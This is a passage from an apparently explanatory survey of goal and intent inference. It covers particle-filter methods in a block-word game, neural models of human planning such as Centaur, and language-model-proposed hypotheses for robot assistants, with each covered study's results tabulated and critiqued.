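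With two particles, the algorithm proposes two words at each step and replays all the steps so far for each one. Over 10 steps, this takes at most 2 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 iterations. Extending the plans of up to two older particles at each of the nine steps after the first takes at most 2 × 100 × 9 = 1,800 more. The total is at most 12,800, about a sixty-third of the work.

The computation needed to replay the past grows with the square of the number of steps in the record. At that rate, the saving would disappear after about 800 steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that growth is closer to linear in practice, because the algorithm can reuse earlier calculations, and that a variant that forgets old observations could guarantee linear growth.

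They also measured the running time on a laptop. Goal accuracy here means the average probability that a method gave to the true word.

| Method | Seconds per action | Goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 20 particles | 0.44 | 0.173 |
| Proposals alone, 2 particles | 0.0004 | 0.145 |

Open-ended SIPS surprisingly scored higher than exact inference, which it approximates. With enough particles, the two should give the same answer, so a better approximation can't explain the higher score. The cause is probably a bias towards words that complete the letters already stacked, which happened to help in most of these scenarios. Exact inference might have scored higher on a different set.

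Using more particles made the results more consistent but no more accurate on average. The standard deviation of the probability given to the true word fell from 0.218 with two particles to 0.069 with 20. Consistency matters for a system that has to help someone right away, because it gets only one run.

In this game, using extra computation to simulate the person's planning more carefully helped more than using it to keep more guesses about her goal. With a more informed search and a plan update at every step, the accuracy of exact inference rose to 0.186 and that of open-ended SIPS with 20 particles rose to 0.204. This took about five times as much computing time.

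### How people play Block Words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States for the 2024 study. Each watched eight of 16 scenarios and typed in guesses as the tower grew. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. In some scenarios, observers could guess the word by completing the latest tower. Others made the obvious guess irrational (as with "pink"), misled observers, or had an uncommon word as the answer.

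The researchers compared distributions of guesses by their overlap, which is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no words. If one observer is certain of "pink" and another splits evenly between "pink" and "sink", their overlap is 0.33.

| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
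| Other people | 0.44 |

Open-ended SIPS comes closest to people, and it did best with only two particles, but its lead is small. The scenarios with irrational guesses give stronger evidence, because both people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate there than proposals alone. People therefore seem to check their guesses against what a sensible player would do.

The study may overstate how often people filter their guesses. The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participants had added guesses without ever removing any. The researchers assumed these participants had misunderstood the instructions, but some may not have been filtering their guesses.

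In the study, raw word frequencies, a ready-made prior, also matched people's guesses badly, because people expect a wider range of words in a word game than in ordinary text. The fit improved when the researchers flattened the frequencies with a temperature of 4. In the usual form of this adjustment, a word that is 10,000 times as common as another becomes only 10 times as likely. When the researchers used the raw frequencies for both the prior and the proposals, the fit was poor even with 50 particles.

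### When the right goal never comes up

In one scenario, the answer is "chump", and the early moves make "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step. Open-ended SIPS with two particles mostly missed it too. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability by the tenth step, despite its low prior.

A low prior and a low chance of being proposed have different effects. A goal with a low prior can still become probable as evidence accumulates, but a goal that the algorithm hasn't proposed has no particle, so evidence can't raise its probability. Suppose each proposal has a 1% chance of being "chump". With two proposals per step, the chance that "chump" is proposed within ten steps is only 18%. When it is proposed, dividing by 0.01 multiplies its weight by 100, and it may suddenly outweigh the other goals. The weights are correct when averaged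 over a great many runs, but in a single run the true goal usually has a probability of zero and the wrong goals share all the probability.

With 50 particles, the chance that "chump" comes up would be over 99%. But if the proposal method can't produce a goal, adding particles doesn't help. Although Open-ended SIPS in principle allows any word in the dictionary, it only considers the words it proposes. An observer can therefore be misspecified in effect even when the true goal is in the official hypothesis space.

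The quality of the proposals matters most when there are few of them. With two particles, the algorithm's accuracy was 0.115 when it started from a random tower, compared with 0.153 for the full strategy in the same test. With five particles, the two were about equal, at 0.162 and 0.163. Checking can make up for weak proposals if the right goal is sometimes among them.

A system also needs a way to detect when none of its guesses is right. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) help people steer a robot arm with a joystick, using a language model to propose goals and a particle filter to weight them. If, for every proposed goal, the person's movements point away from what the robot would do, the robot stops helping, and the next proposals take the failure into account. Each goal's weight is capped at 0.95, so the robot never treats any goal as certain.

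Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. With it, they succeeded about as often and as quickly as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering. Eleven of them preferred it to the alternatives.

The test for a missing goal seems easy to pass by accident, though. If five proposed goals called for movements in random directions, a movement towards some sixth goal would point away from all five only about once in 32 times. The rest of the time, at least one wrong goal would look plausible. The robot's help is deliberately weak, with the person's input making up 90% of each movement, so a wrong guess does little harm here.

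Fu and colleagues also use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop collecting proposals, which is when no more than 5% of them are goals that have come up only once, for example two out of 40. New goals are then rare, but the person's own goal may still be missing, because a proposer can keep repeating the same goals without ever producing that one.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that can also ask a clarifying question when the answer is likely to be informative enough to justify the interruption. The person can then name a goal that the robot might never have proposed.

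## Can a neural network learn the human model from data?

A method that proposes its own goals still depends on a hand-written planner, and people make mistakes that no researcher has thought of. A neural network might avoid this problem. It is a function with many numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the outputs match the data. A network trained on records of behaviour could learn how people turn goals into actions. The hypothesis space would then include every planner the network can represent, far more than anyone could list.

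### Learning what someone believes

The least ambitious version learns only one part of the planner. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) keeps the Boltzmann rule but lets the person be wrong about what her actions do. For example, someone steering a boat with a tiller for the first time might push the tiller left to go left, which turns the boat right. An observer who assumes she understands tillers will think she wants to go right.

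He can discover her mistake by first watching her on trips where he knows the destination. Let T(s′|s,a) be the probability that she thinks action a will take her from state s to state s′. Her beliefs determine her Q-values:

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is a smoothed version of the best Q-value available from s′. On these trips the observer knows the reward R, so the unknowns are her beliefs and the Q-values that follow from them. The algorithm adjusts both to make her recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty whenever the two sides of the equation differ. The observer can then use the learned beliefs to interpret trips whose destination he doesn't know.

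One known destination isn't enough to learn what a person believes about the effects of their actions. If a sailor always heads for the same jetty, the belief that any movement of the tiller leads straight there would explain everything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, up to 49 in a 7-by-7 grid. Their simulated users had scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. A standard IRL method could recover these users' rewards only when given the learned beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

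The study with 12 people used Lunar Lander. Nine landing sites served as the known tasks, and each person played 45 games with help and 45 without. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and estimated which would make people's play look sensible. A game that ran more slowly than the real one explained their play best. This fits with what Hong and colleagues later found, that players of this game tend to misjudge gravity. For each button press, the assistance then inferred where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

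These effects are large for such a small study, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs than they look. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. "Intent" here meant the position a player wanted to reach next, so the study didn't test whether the method can infer what a person wants overall.

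The model of beliefs in the continuous tasks had only a few adjustable parameters. Reddy and colleagues say a richer model would need a better way to exclude strange beliefs.

### Learning the whole planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, replaced the entire planner with a network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its design imitates a standard planning calculation, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours.

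The network is differentiable, so the researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight, or in the reward on any square, would alter the predicted actions. They can adjust the weights until the network predicts the person's actions if they know the rewards, or adjust the rewards instead if they already trust the weights.

Letting both vary freely would bring back the woman who hates the station and keeps going there by mistake. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and they add one of two further assumptions:

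- They know what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns how she plans from those tasks, and the researchers then freeze its weights and infer her rewards in the others.
- She is close to optimal. The network first learns to copy a simulated perfect planner, and only then do the weights and the rewards change to fit her behaviour.

The tests used simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive, one sophisticated), and one was short-sighted. Of the other two, one was overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve. A perfect planner then acted on the inferred rewards, and the table shows how much of the available true reward it earned, averaged over each group.

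| How the observer models the person | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that copies a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that copies a Boltzmann planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near perfect, then adjusts | 84–87% | 86% | 85–86% |
| Exact planning calculation, no network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

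The range in the fourth row covers two ways of adjusting the weights and rewards, together or in turn.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner beats assuming the wrong one, but that the benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network instead of an exact calculation. They base this on results for the perfect planner, where the exact calculation earned 98% and the learned planners about 87%. The comparison also holds for most people without noise, but it reverses for people with noise, because an exact calculation with the wrong assumptions does badly.

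Much of the learned planner's advantage over assuming a perfect planner comes from coping with noise, which an observer could also do by estimating β. The clearest sign that the network learned a real bias is that it earned about 99% for both noisy discounters, against 77% and 75% for the assumed Boltzmann planner. For the noisy overconfident person, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann planner, at 79% against 84%.

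The same experiments show that a model can predict moves well and still infer rewards poorly. One version of the network, trained without known rewards or a near-perfect start, predicted 62–73% of moves correctly on new maps, more than any other method. Yet a planner that acted on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the available reward. The exact calculation predicted only 20–26% of moves correctly, but a planner using its inferred rewards earned 72%.

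The learned planner also needed an unrealistic amount of data. In the version with known rewards, the network was trained on a complete policy for each of 7,000 maps. Every map had at least 98 open squares, so to supply the same data, one person whose goals the researchers already knew would have to make more than 680,000 choices. Shah and colleagues tested no real people. In 2025, *Supervised Reward Inference* returned to training on known rewards.

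### A distribution over habits

Some models fall between a single β and a learned planner. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the state, which would suit a woman who is careful at busy junctions and careless at quiet ones. But unless β is negative, the best action is still at least as likely as any other, so the model can't represent someone who reliably takes the longer route.

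Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, deal with exactly this kind of person. In their example, someone walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. If the observer knows her reward function, the Boltzmann rule treats every morning as a fresh draw, so it predicts the shortest route on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions:

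P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. She is more likely to have a policy with a higher J(π), but she keeps whichever one she has, so each of her actions is evidence about the next.

Suppose the woman on her way to the station has a habit of taking either the side streets or the square, and follows it on 90% of mornings. Because the side streets are shorter, the observer initially assigns probability 0.75 to that habit and 0.25 to the square. He therefore expects to see her in the square with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. After he sees her there on two mornings, the probability that the square is her habit rises to 0.96. He then expects her there on the third morning with probability 0.87, whereas a Boltzmann model that began at 0.3 would still predict 0.3.

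Habits also change what the observer can infer about her wants from her route. Suppose that if she liked the square, the probabilities of the two habits would be swapped, and a Boltzmann model would give the square a probability of 0.7 each morning. Under the Boltzmann model, ten mornings in the square favour the hypothesis that she likes it by about 4,800 to 1. With habits, they favour it by only 3 to 1, because a single habit explains all ten mornings. The observer is much less likely to conclude wrongly that she likes the square, but he also learns less from repetition if she does like it. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, but their experiments assumed known rewards, and they left that test to later work.

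The main difficulty is computational, because there are far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes the current state and a string of random numbers, z. Each z makes the network follow one policy, so drawing a new z draws a new policy. In a small grid where an agent fetches apples from behind an obstacle, one number in z came to control which way the agent went around the obstacle to reach the apples, and another controlled its route back.

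Training favours policies that earn a lot of reward and differ from one another. Measuring that variety directly is intractable, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the first network's policies from random ones. The average of its score d(π) estimates how far the two sets differ, and training maximizes the average of

β J(π) − d(π)

To predict a person's next action, the observer needs to know which values of z fit that person's earlier actions. The researchers drew 50,000 policies, let each play one game, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the earlier ones. The transformer learns to update its predictions according to Bayes' rule without calculating a posterior. It gave better predictions than estimating z directly, which was also slow.

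Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model and the Boltzmann model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan's model was trained without human data but predicted nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other players. It adapted to each person within a game of about three minutes.

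Some of this success is less impressive than it sounds, because the players did nothing in most time steps, which inflates the score of any model that expects them to stand still. Largely for that reason, even a version with no information about the goal seemed to rival the imitation network. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out those steps, the Boltzmann model's predictions improved, but their own model's predictions were still better.

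The training settings imply about 50 million steps of simulated play per kitchen, for one known reward function. An observer who didn't know the goal would have to repeat this training for every candidate reward function or train one network to handle them all.

### Ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) relied much more on data in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which presents Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychological experiments. They described 160 experiments in ordinary language, covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices, and called the collection Psych-101. One transcript, for example, includes the instruction to win as many points as possible from two slot machines, then lists each choice and its result.

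The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They left its weights unchanged, added 0.15% as many new ones, and trained only the new ones. Training counted only errors in predicting people's responses and took about five days on one graphics processor.

The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models from psychology. The score is the average negative log likelihood, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of 0.64 to the choice the person made, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of 0.57.

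| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, a number not in the training data | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new field | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues also had it play by itself, feeding its own choices back in. In one slot-machine task, it scored about as well as people. In another task, its simulated players, like human players, included some who planned ahead, some who repeated whatever had worked before, and some who mixed the two.

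### What the critics dispute

Published critics of Centaur mostly accept that it predicts well but question what that shows. *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Psych-101 a valuable resource but denies that the model is a theory. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* praises the predictions but suggests that Centaur may make them without doing the tasks as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mental processes.

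A news report, Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, describes tests of Centaur by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. The team could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody can trust it to generalize beyond its training data.

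Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that researchers can express in natural language. The digit test is a fair objection to that claim, especially since Psych-101 includes experiments on remembering digits. The test matters less for tasks that closely resemble the training data, where Centaur predicts well. In the same report, Binz suggests more modest uses, such as testing an experiment on Centaur before recruiting people, or developing new theories. The paper describes turning the model into a theory of cognition as the next step.

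### Is there a goal inside the predictor?

One example in Psych-101 offers a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. The participant takes the 3 points, although the gamble is worth 3.2 on average. Centaur can learn to predict this choice without determining whether she wants certainty or misjudges the odds, but a system choosing on her behalf would need that information.

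Some of the instructions in Centaur's input state a goal, so an observer could try to use Centaur for inverse planning. He would write one version of the instructions for each possible goal and check which version made the person's choices most probable. If Centaur typically gave each of her choices a probability of 0.64 under one goal and 0.57 under another, 20 choices would favour the first goal by about 10 to 1.

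This would work only if Centaur's predictions depended on the stated goal as people's choices do. If it had learned to predict people from their earlier choices alone, every version would give similar probabilities and the comparison would be uninformative. Even a model that followed the instructions perfectly would have learned mostly about goals that experimenters assign, which may be of little help in inferring the goals people choose for themselves.

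Centaur's internal states predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, but its parts are no more labelled than a brain's.

Researchers have had more success extracting a readable planner. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. One suggestion was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model and scored it by the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes both poor predictions and extra parameters. It scored 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

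The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the readable model didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, and the score improved to 71.7. The new model predicts as well as Centaur and is still readable.

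Using the large network to see what a short model has missed is a promising way to find planners that nobody has thought of. But the case study assumed that people wanted the better product. It also used an experiment from Psych-101, so Centaur had already trained on other people's choices in it.

### What moves into training

A trained network can interpret behaviour quickly because most of the computation happens during training. Testing 48 million human models on one 20-step walk takes 26 hours, by the earlier estimate. If a network needed ten days of training on simulated walkers drawn from those models, and then a second per walk, it would save time by the tenth walk. Its answers would be approximate, and adding a new kind of walker would mean simulating her and training the network again. The network may still give a confident answer about a kind of walker that isn't in its training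 data.

Doing more computation before the first observation doesn't remove the need for assumptions about what people want. Reddy and colleagues' method needs tasks where the goal is already known, as does one of Shah and colleagues' two methods. Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments start from a known reward function. Centaur doesn't need a known reward function because it predicts choices without identifying which ones are mistakes.

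Known goals are easy to find in games, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. A network might learn from games that a player who avoids risks is usually making a mistake. If it applied that pattern to a woman who turns down a risky new job, it would infer that she wanted the job.

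## Can language models supply the hypotheses?

A woman who turns down a risky job may dislike risk, but she may also have a sick parent nearby or have heard that the company is about to be sold. Language models are trained on enough text about people's lives to suggest explanations like the last two, which a researcher might never list. In several systems from 2025, a language model writes the hypotheses and a separate program calculates how well each one explains what the person did.

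Designs differ in how much the language model contributes. It can name goals for an existing planner, as in Fu and colleagues' joystick system, pick out the circumstances that matter, or write a complete small model of the person and her surroundings. In each, a planner or some other calculation still supplies the likelihood.

Other systems also use the language model to estimate the likelihood. At the junction, the observer could ask it how likely someone who wants the station is to turn left. This takes no planning and works even in situations that nobody knows how to simulate. But the estimates may be inconsistent. If the language model gives 0.9 for left and 0.3 for right, no consistent model of the person could have produced these numbers, because they sum to more than 1, but Bayes' rule will still turn them into a posterior.

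### A small model for each scene

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set up the problem and a separate algorithm to do the inference. Its system, LIRAS, starts from a written description and the frames of a simple animation. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, turns the description into formal rules about what exists and what each action does. It then specifies the agent, including its possible goals, what it can see and which costs are unknown. Gemini also reads each frame one grid square at a time. An extended version of SIPS, the particle filter from the gem game, then uses inverse planning and can infer beliefs, rewards and costs as well as goals.

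The tests used two classic sets of scenes and five versions of the gem game. In one set, a student walks round a campus looking for a food truck, and observers judge what he believes and wants. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and observers judge how costly the terrain is and how valuable the packages are. For the gem game, Ying and colleagues changed the rules in the written instructions and recruited 20 people for each version. The table gives each method's correlation with people's judgements.

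| Judgement | LIRAS | Gemini, given LIRAS's model | Gemini alone | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Student's desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Gems, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gems, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
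| Gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Gems, key and door differ in colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Gems, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two columns of figures. Gemini wrote the same kind of formal model in both, but in the second it also had to draw the conclusions itself, and the average correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.24. So Gemini could describe a situation well enough for a planner to reason about it, but couldn't do the reasoning itself. The comparison doesn't quite test language models as a source of likelihoods, because Gemini had to give final answers instead of probabilities for Bayes' rule.

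According to the abstract, LIRAS did better than the alternatives in every domain, but o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, scored slightly higher on three of the nine measures. Those differences are well within the margin of error. LIRAS leads most clearly on the food truck scenes and the value of the packages.

One gem scene shows what the planner contributes. A character walks up a few steps and turns right, towards a blue key. Under the usual rules, people think it wants gem B, because a character heading for any other gem would have fetched a closer key on the left. If keys are reusable, the key on the right opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings shift in the same way, while the language models on their own still rate B as more likely.

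Ying and colleagues also tried AutoToM, another 2025 system, which uses calls to a language model within a Bayesian procedure. AutoToM reads only text, so they first had Gemini or GPT-4o describe the animations. The descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM had little chance of succeeding, and the test doesn't show how well it reasons from accurate ones.

LIRAS needs only one working model per scene and runs its inference on an ordinary PC. Reading the images takes more effort, since a 10-by-10 maze shown in 12 frames has 1,200 squares to identify. Gemini also makes mistakes in the rules, so the system generates new versions until one runs, though that version may still describe the scene wrongly.

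The language model has little to invent in these scenes, because the instructions name the gems and list every action the character can take. LIRAS also gives every goal it generates the same prior probability. Equal priors are sensible in a maze, but at the junction at three in the morning they would make the café as likely a destination as the station.

### Adding what nobody mentioned

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. Its system reads a short account of a sports tournament and estimates how strong each athlete is, how hard she tried and who would win the next match. This resembles the problem of the bad driver, since an athlete may lose because she is weak or because she doesn't much care.

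The language model is Llama 3.1 70B, which Centaur is also based on. It first translates the reported facts and the questions into code. Then it writes eight versions of the relevant background knowledge, such as how strength and effort combine to move a canoe, scores them itself and keeps the best. It turns that version into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices each time it runs. Each run generates an imaginary tournament. The computer discards the runs that contradict the reported facts and uses the rest to answer the questions.

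Hand-written models can't use a new fact of a kind they weren't built to handle. For example, a model with variables only for strength and effort can't represent the fact that Ness has just had an energy drink. Wong and colleagues' system adds a variable for the drink and, in one program, multiplies her pulling strength by 1.3.

They tested this in three experiments. In one, 78 people read detailed explanations of how each sport works, and in another, 80 people read vaguer ones. In the third, 20 people made up extra comments, such as the one about the energy drink, and another 20 judged the tournaments with those comments included. The system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. Llama did worse than the system overall when it answered directly, especially with the extra comments, but did about equally well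 on the biathlon. It tended to change its answers too much after surprising results. For example, a single loss by a fast runner could reverse its assessment of her.

Throwing away runs can waste a lot of computation. In one of the programs, an athlete pulls a shoulder muscle in 5% of matches, so if the account says that Kay pulled a muscle in the first match, only one run in 20 is usable. If the account also gives three results that each had a 50% chance, only one in eight of those runs matches, and it takes about 80,000 attempts to get 500 usable runs. Wong and colleagues collected 1,000 usable runs for each program in the first two experiments but only 500 in the third, because the more complicated accounts took so long.

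### Goals as programs for a robot

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a language model to infer multi-step goals. A robot watches a person do a chore one to three times, infers the person's goal, and then carries it out with different objects in a different arrangement.

Each hypothesis is a short Python program that looks at the objects in a scene and returns a task for a planner. The task can include facts to make true, subgoals in a fixed order, and constraints to obey along the way. In one example, the chore is putting the utensils upright in a pot in order of size. The program finds whatever utensils are in the scene, sorts them, and makes placing each one a subgoal. It doesn't copy the person's movements, so it still works if the new scene has a ladle instead of a spatula.

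The number of such programs grows very fast, even in the researchers' first test world, a flat one where the chore is to move coloured shapes around a table. A program can specify one of seven colours, one of three shapes and one of two extremes of size, or leave any of these open, which gives 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 groups of objects. With 14 places to put them, that makes 1,344 simple tasks, about 1.8 million ordered pairs and 2.4 billion ordered triples. The planner can't score them all, so a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, proposes a few.

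### How the planner scores a program

The planner is hierarchical. It first chooses a plan, such as "pick up the mug, put it on the coaster", and then works out grips and movements. The likelihood has the same two levels:

P(demonstration | program) = Σ P(movement | plan) × P(plan | program)

The sum runs over the plans that could have produced the demonstration. Each level has its own β, as in Cundy and Filan's model of Wikispeedia players. The probability of a plan depends on how costly it is to carry out:

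P(plan | program) ∝ exp(−β_plan × F)

F = −(1/β_move) × log(average of exp(−β_move × cost))

The average runs over many attempts by the planner to carry out the plan, and a failed attempt counts as 0, so F reflects both cost and the risk of failure. Suppose a person can reach a mug through a narrow gap between bottles at a cost of 1, but only one attempt in 100 works. Going round the bottles costs 2 and always works. With β_move at 1, F is 5.6 for the gap and 2 for the way round. With β_plan at 0.5, she goes round with probability 0.86. If the planner compared only the lowest-cost successful attempts, that probability would be 0.38.

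The planner also has to consider plans the person didn't use. A detour is evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan was available, so the method collects the plans that fit the demonstration and adds alternatives that would have completed the same task.

A further calculation favors more specific programs. Suppose that only 5% of the planner's efficient ways of putting a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. If the person keeps it upright, a program that requires this gets a likelihood 20 times as high as one that doesn't. After three such demonstrations, the ratio is 8,000 to 1. The method estimates these percentages in stages, adding one requirement at a time, because plans generated without any requirements might never satisfy all of them at once.

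Any requirement that the demonstrations satisfy by chance gets the same reward. If someone happens to move the red cup before the blue one three times, and either order was equally likely each time, the evidence favours a rule about order by 8 to 1. The method has an optional penalty for long programs, which can outweigh such a coincidence.

### One demonstration, from proposal to score

In one of Zandonati and colleagues' examples, a person tidies a table by putting fruit in a bowl and then utensils in a cup. The inference goes like this:

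1. The software reconstructs the scene from two cameras and records which facts are true in each frame, such as whether the spoon is in the cup.
2. Gemini proposes programs. One puts the fruit away first and the utensils second, and another does the reverse.
3. The planner checks each program against the record. The reversed program fails, because its second stage finishes before its first, so it scores 0. The other scores 0.08.
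4. Gemini receives the scores and a description of the failure, and proposes changes. One new program keeps the successful order and adds a requirement that the utensils stand upright. It scores 0.12.
5. After the last round, the robot keeps the program with the highest score and plans from it in new scenes.

The scores compare programs only within the current pool, so they aren't probabilities over all possible programs. If 0.08 and 0.12 are comparable, the upright version leads by only 3 to 2, which is far from enough to settle whether the person cared about uprightness. The robot nevertheless acts on the highest-scoring program and ignores the rest, which Zandonati and colleagues list as something to improve.

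Unlike open-ended SIPS, this procedure doesn't correct for how likely the proposer is to suggest each goal, and Zandonati and colleagues accept that the loop isn't a principled way of sampling from the posterior. Its advantage is that it gives the proposer the reason a guess failed, whereas open-ended SIPS only proposes again from the latest blocks.

### Results on the table and with the robot

Of the 35 tasks in the flat test world, 25 were mainly about where objects should go, and 10 also involved counting, conditions or a fixed order. The comparison system used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could revise its answers but got no scores from the planner. The table shows how often each system's best program achieved the true goal in new scenes.

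| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where objects go | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Where objects go | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| With counting, conditions or order | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Further demonstrations helped the full system much more than they helped the language model alone, but the full system still failed on about three quarters of the trials in the harder group. Zandonati and colleagues also asked people to describe the tasks after watching the same videos, and kept 23 people's answers. People did better than the system's first choice, but the system matched them when it got credit for a correct program anywhere in its top five. The correct program was therefore often among the candidates but not ranked first.

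For the tests with a real robot arm, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, to propose five programs at a time. The tests covered four chores, with demonstrations of two to four minutes each. The full system found the right program for three of the four chores, whether it saw one demonstration or three. The versions without planner scores found none. In new scenes, the full system's plans achieved the goal 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner scores, success after three demonstrations fell to 10%. The paper's headline advantage is smaller than this gap, at 28 percentage points, probably because it compares the full system with the strongest reduced version. Oddly, the language model on its own did better when it wasn't given the reconstructed scene, perhaps because it otherwise wrote programs that fitted that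 scene too closely.

Four chores are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but the gap between three correct programs and none is still striking. The researchers chose the robot's goals, so the experiment tests whether the system recovers a known goal rather than whether it agrees with other observers.

Scoring a program takes much more planning than carrying one out, because the planner needs many ways of executing each plan, including plans the person didn't use. With five programs and three demonstrations, each round needs 15 scorings. The researchers run the attempts in parallel on a graphics processor and reuse results when two programs produce the same task. Reconstructing a scene from its first frame takes about 33 seconds on their workstation. This is slower than open-ended SIPS in the block game, but the robot has to reason about grips and collisions as well as goals.

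### What the proposer leaves out

In principle, a Python program can express almost any goal, but a language model proposes only some of them. In the flat world, the model's instructions included worked examples that closely resemble the test tasks, such as moving the smallest triangle to the top-left corner. For the robot, the instructions listed a ready-made function for keeping objects upright and an example program that used it, so the model could draw on these for the extra requirement in the tidying example. Both systems in each comparison had such help, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. But it means the tests mostly measure how well the language model combines familiar parts.

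Wong and colleagues found the same limit. Their language model stuck closely to the example programs in its instructions, and its answers varied less than people's did. It also couldn't represent the order of events, which it needed for comments about an injury in an earlier match, until the researchers added an example.

The language model may never generate an unusual goal, like the word "chump" in the block game. If it does, Zandonati and colleagues' method doesn't penalize the goal for being unusual, though it has an optional penalty for length. The language model's bias toward common goals therefore affects which programs enter the pool but not how they rank. Feedback from the planner can steer later proposals toward the right program if an early guess is close enough.

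In Wong and colleagues' system, the language model's assumptions about people enter the calculation as probabilities. One canoe-racing program gives strong athletes a 5% chance of making little effort, average ones 20% and weak ones 80%. An observer who learned that an athlete was weak would conclude, at odds of 4 to 1, that she was making little effort, before hearing anything about how she paddled. This is the same mistake as the one about the bad driver, here written into the prior by a language model.

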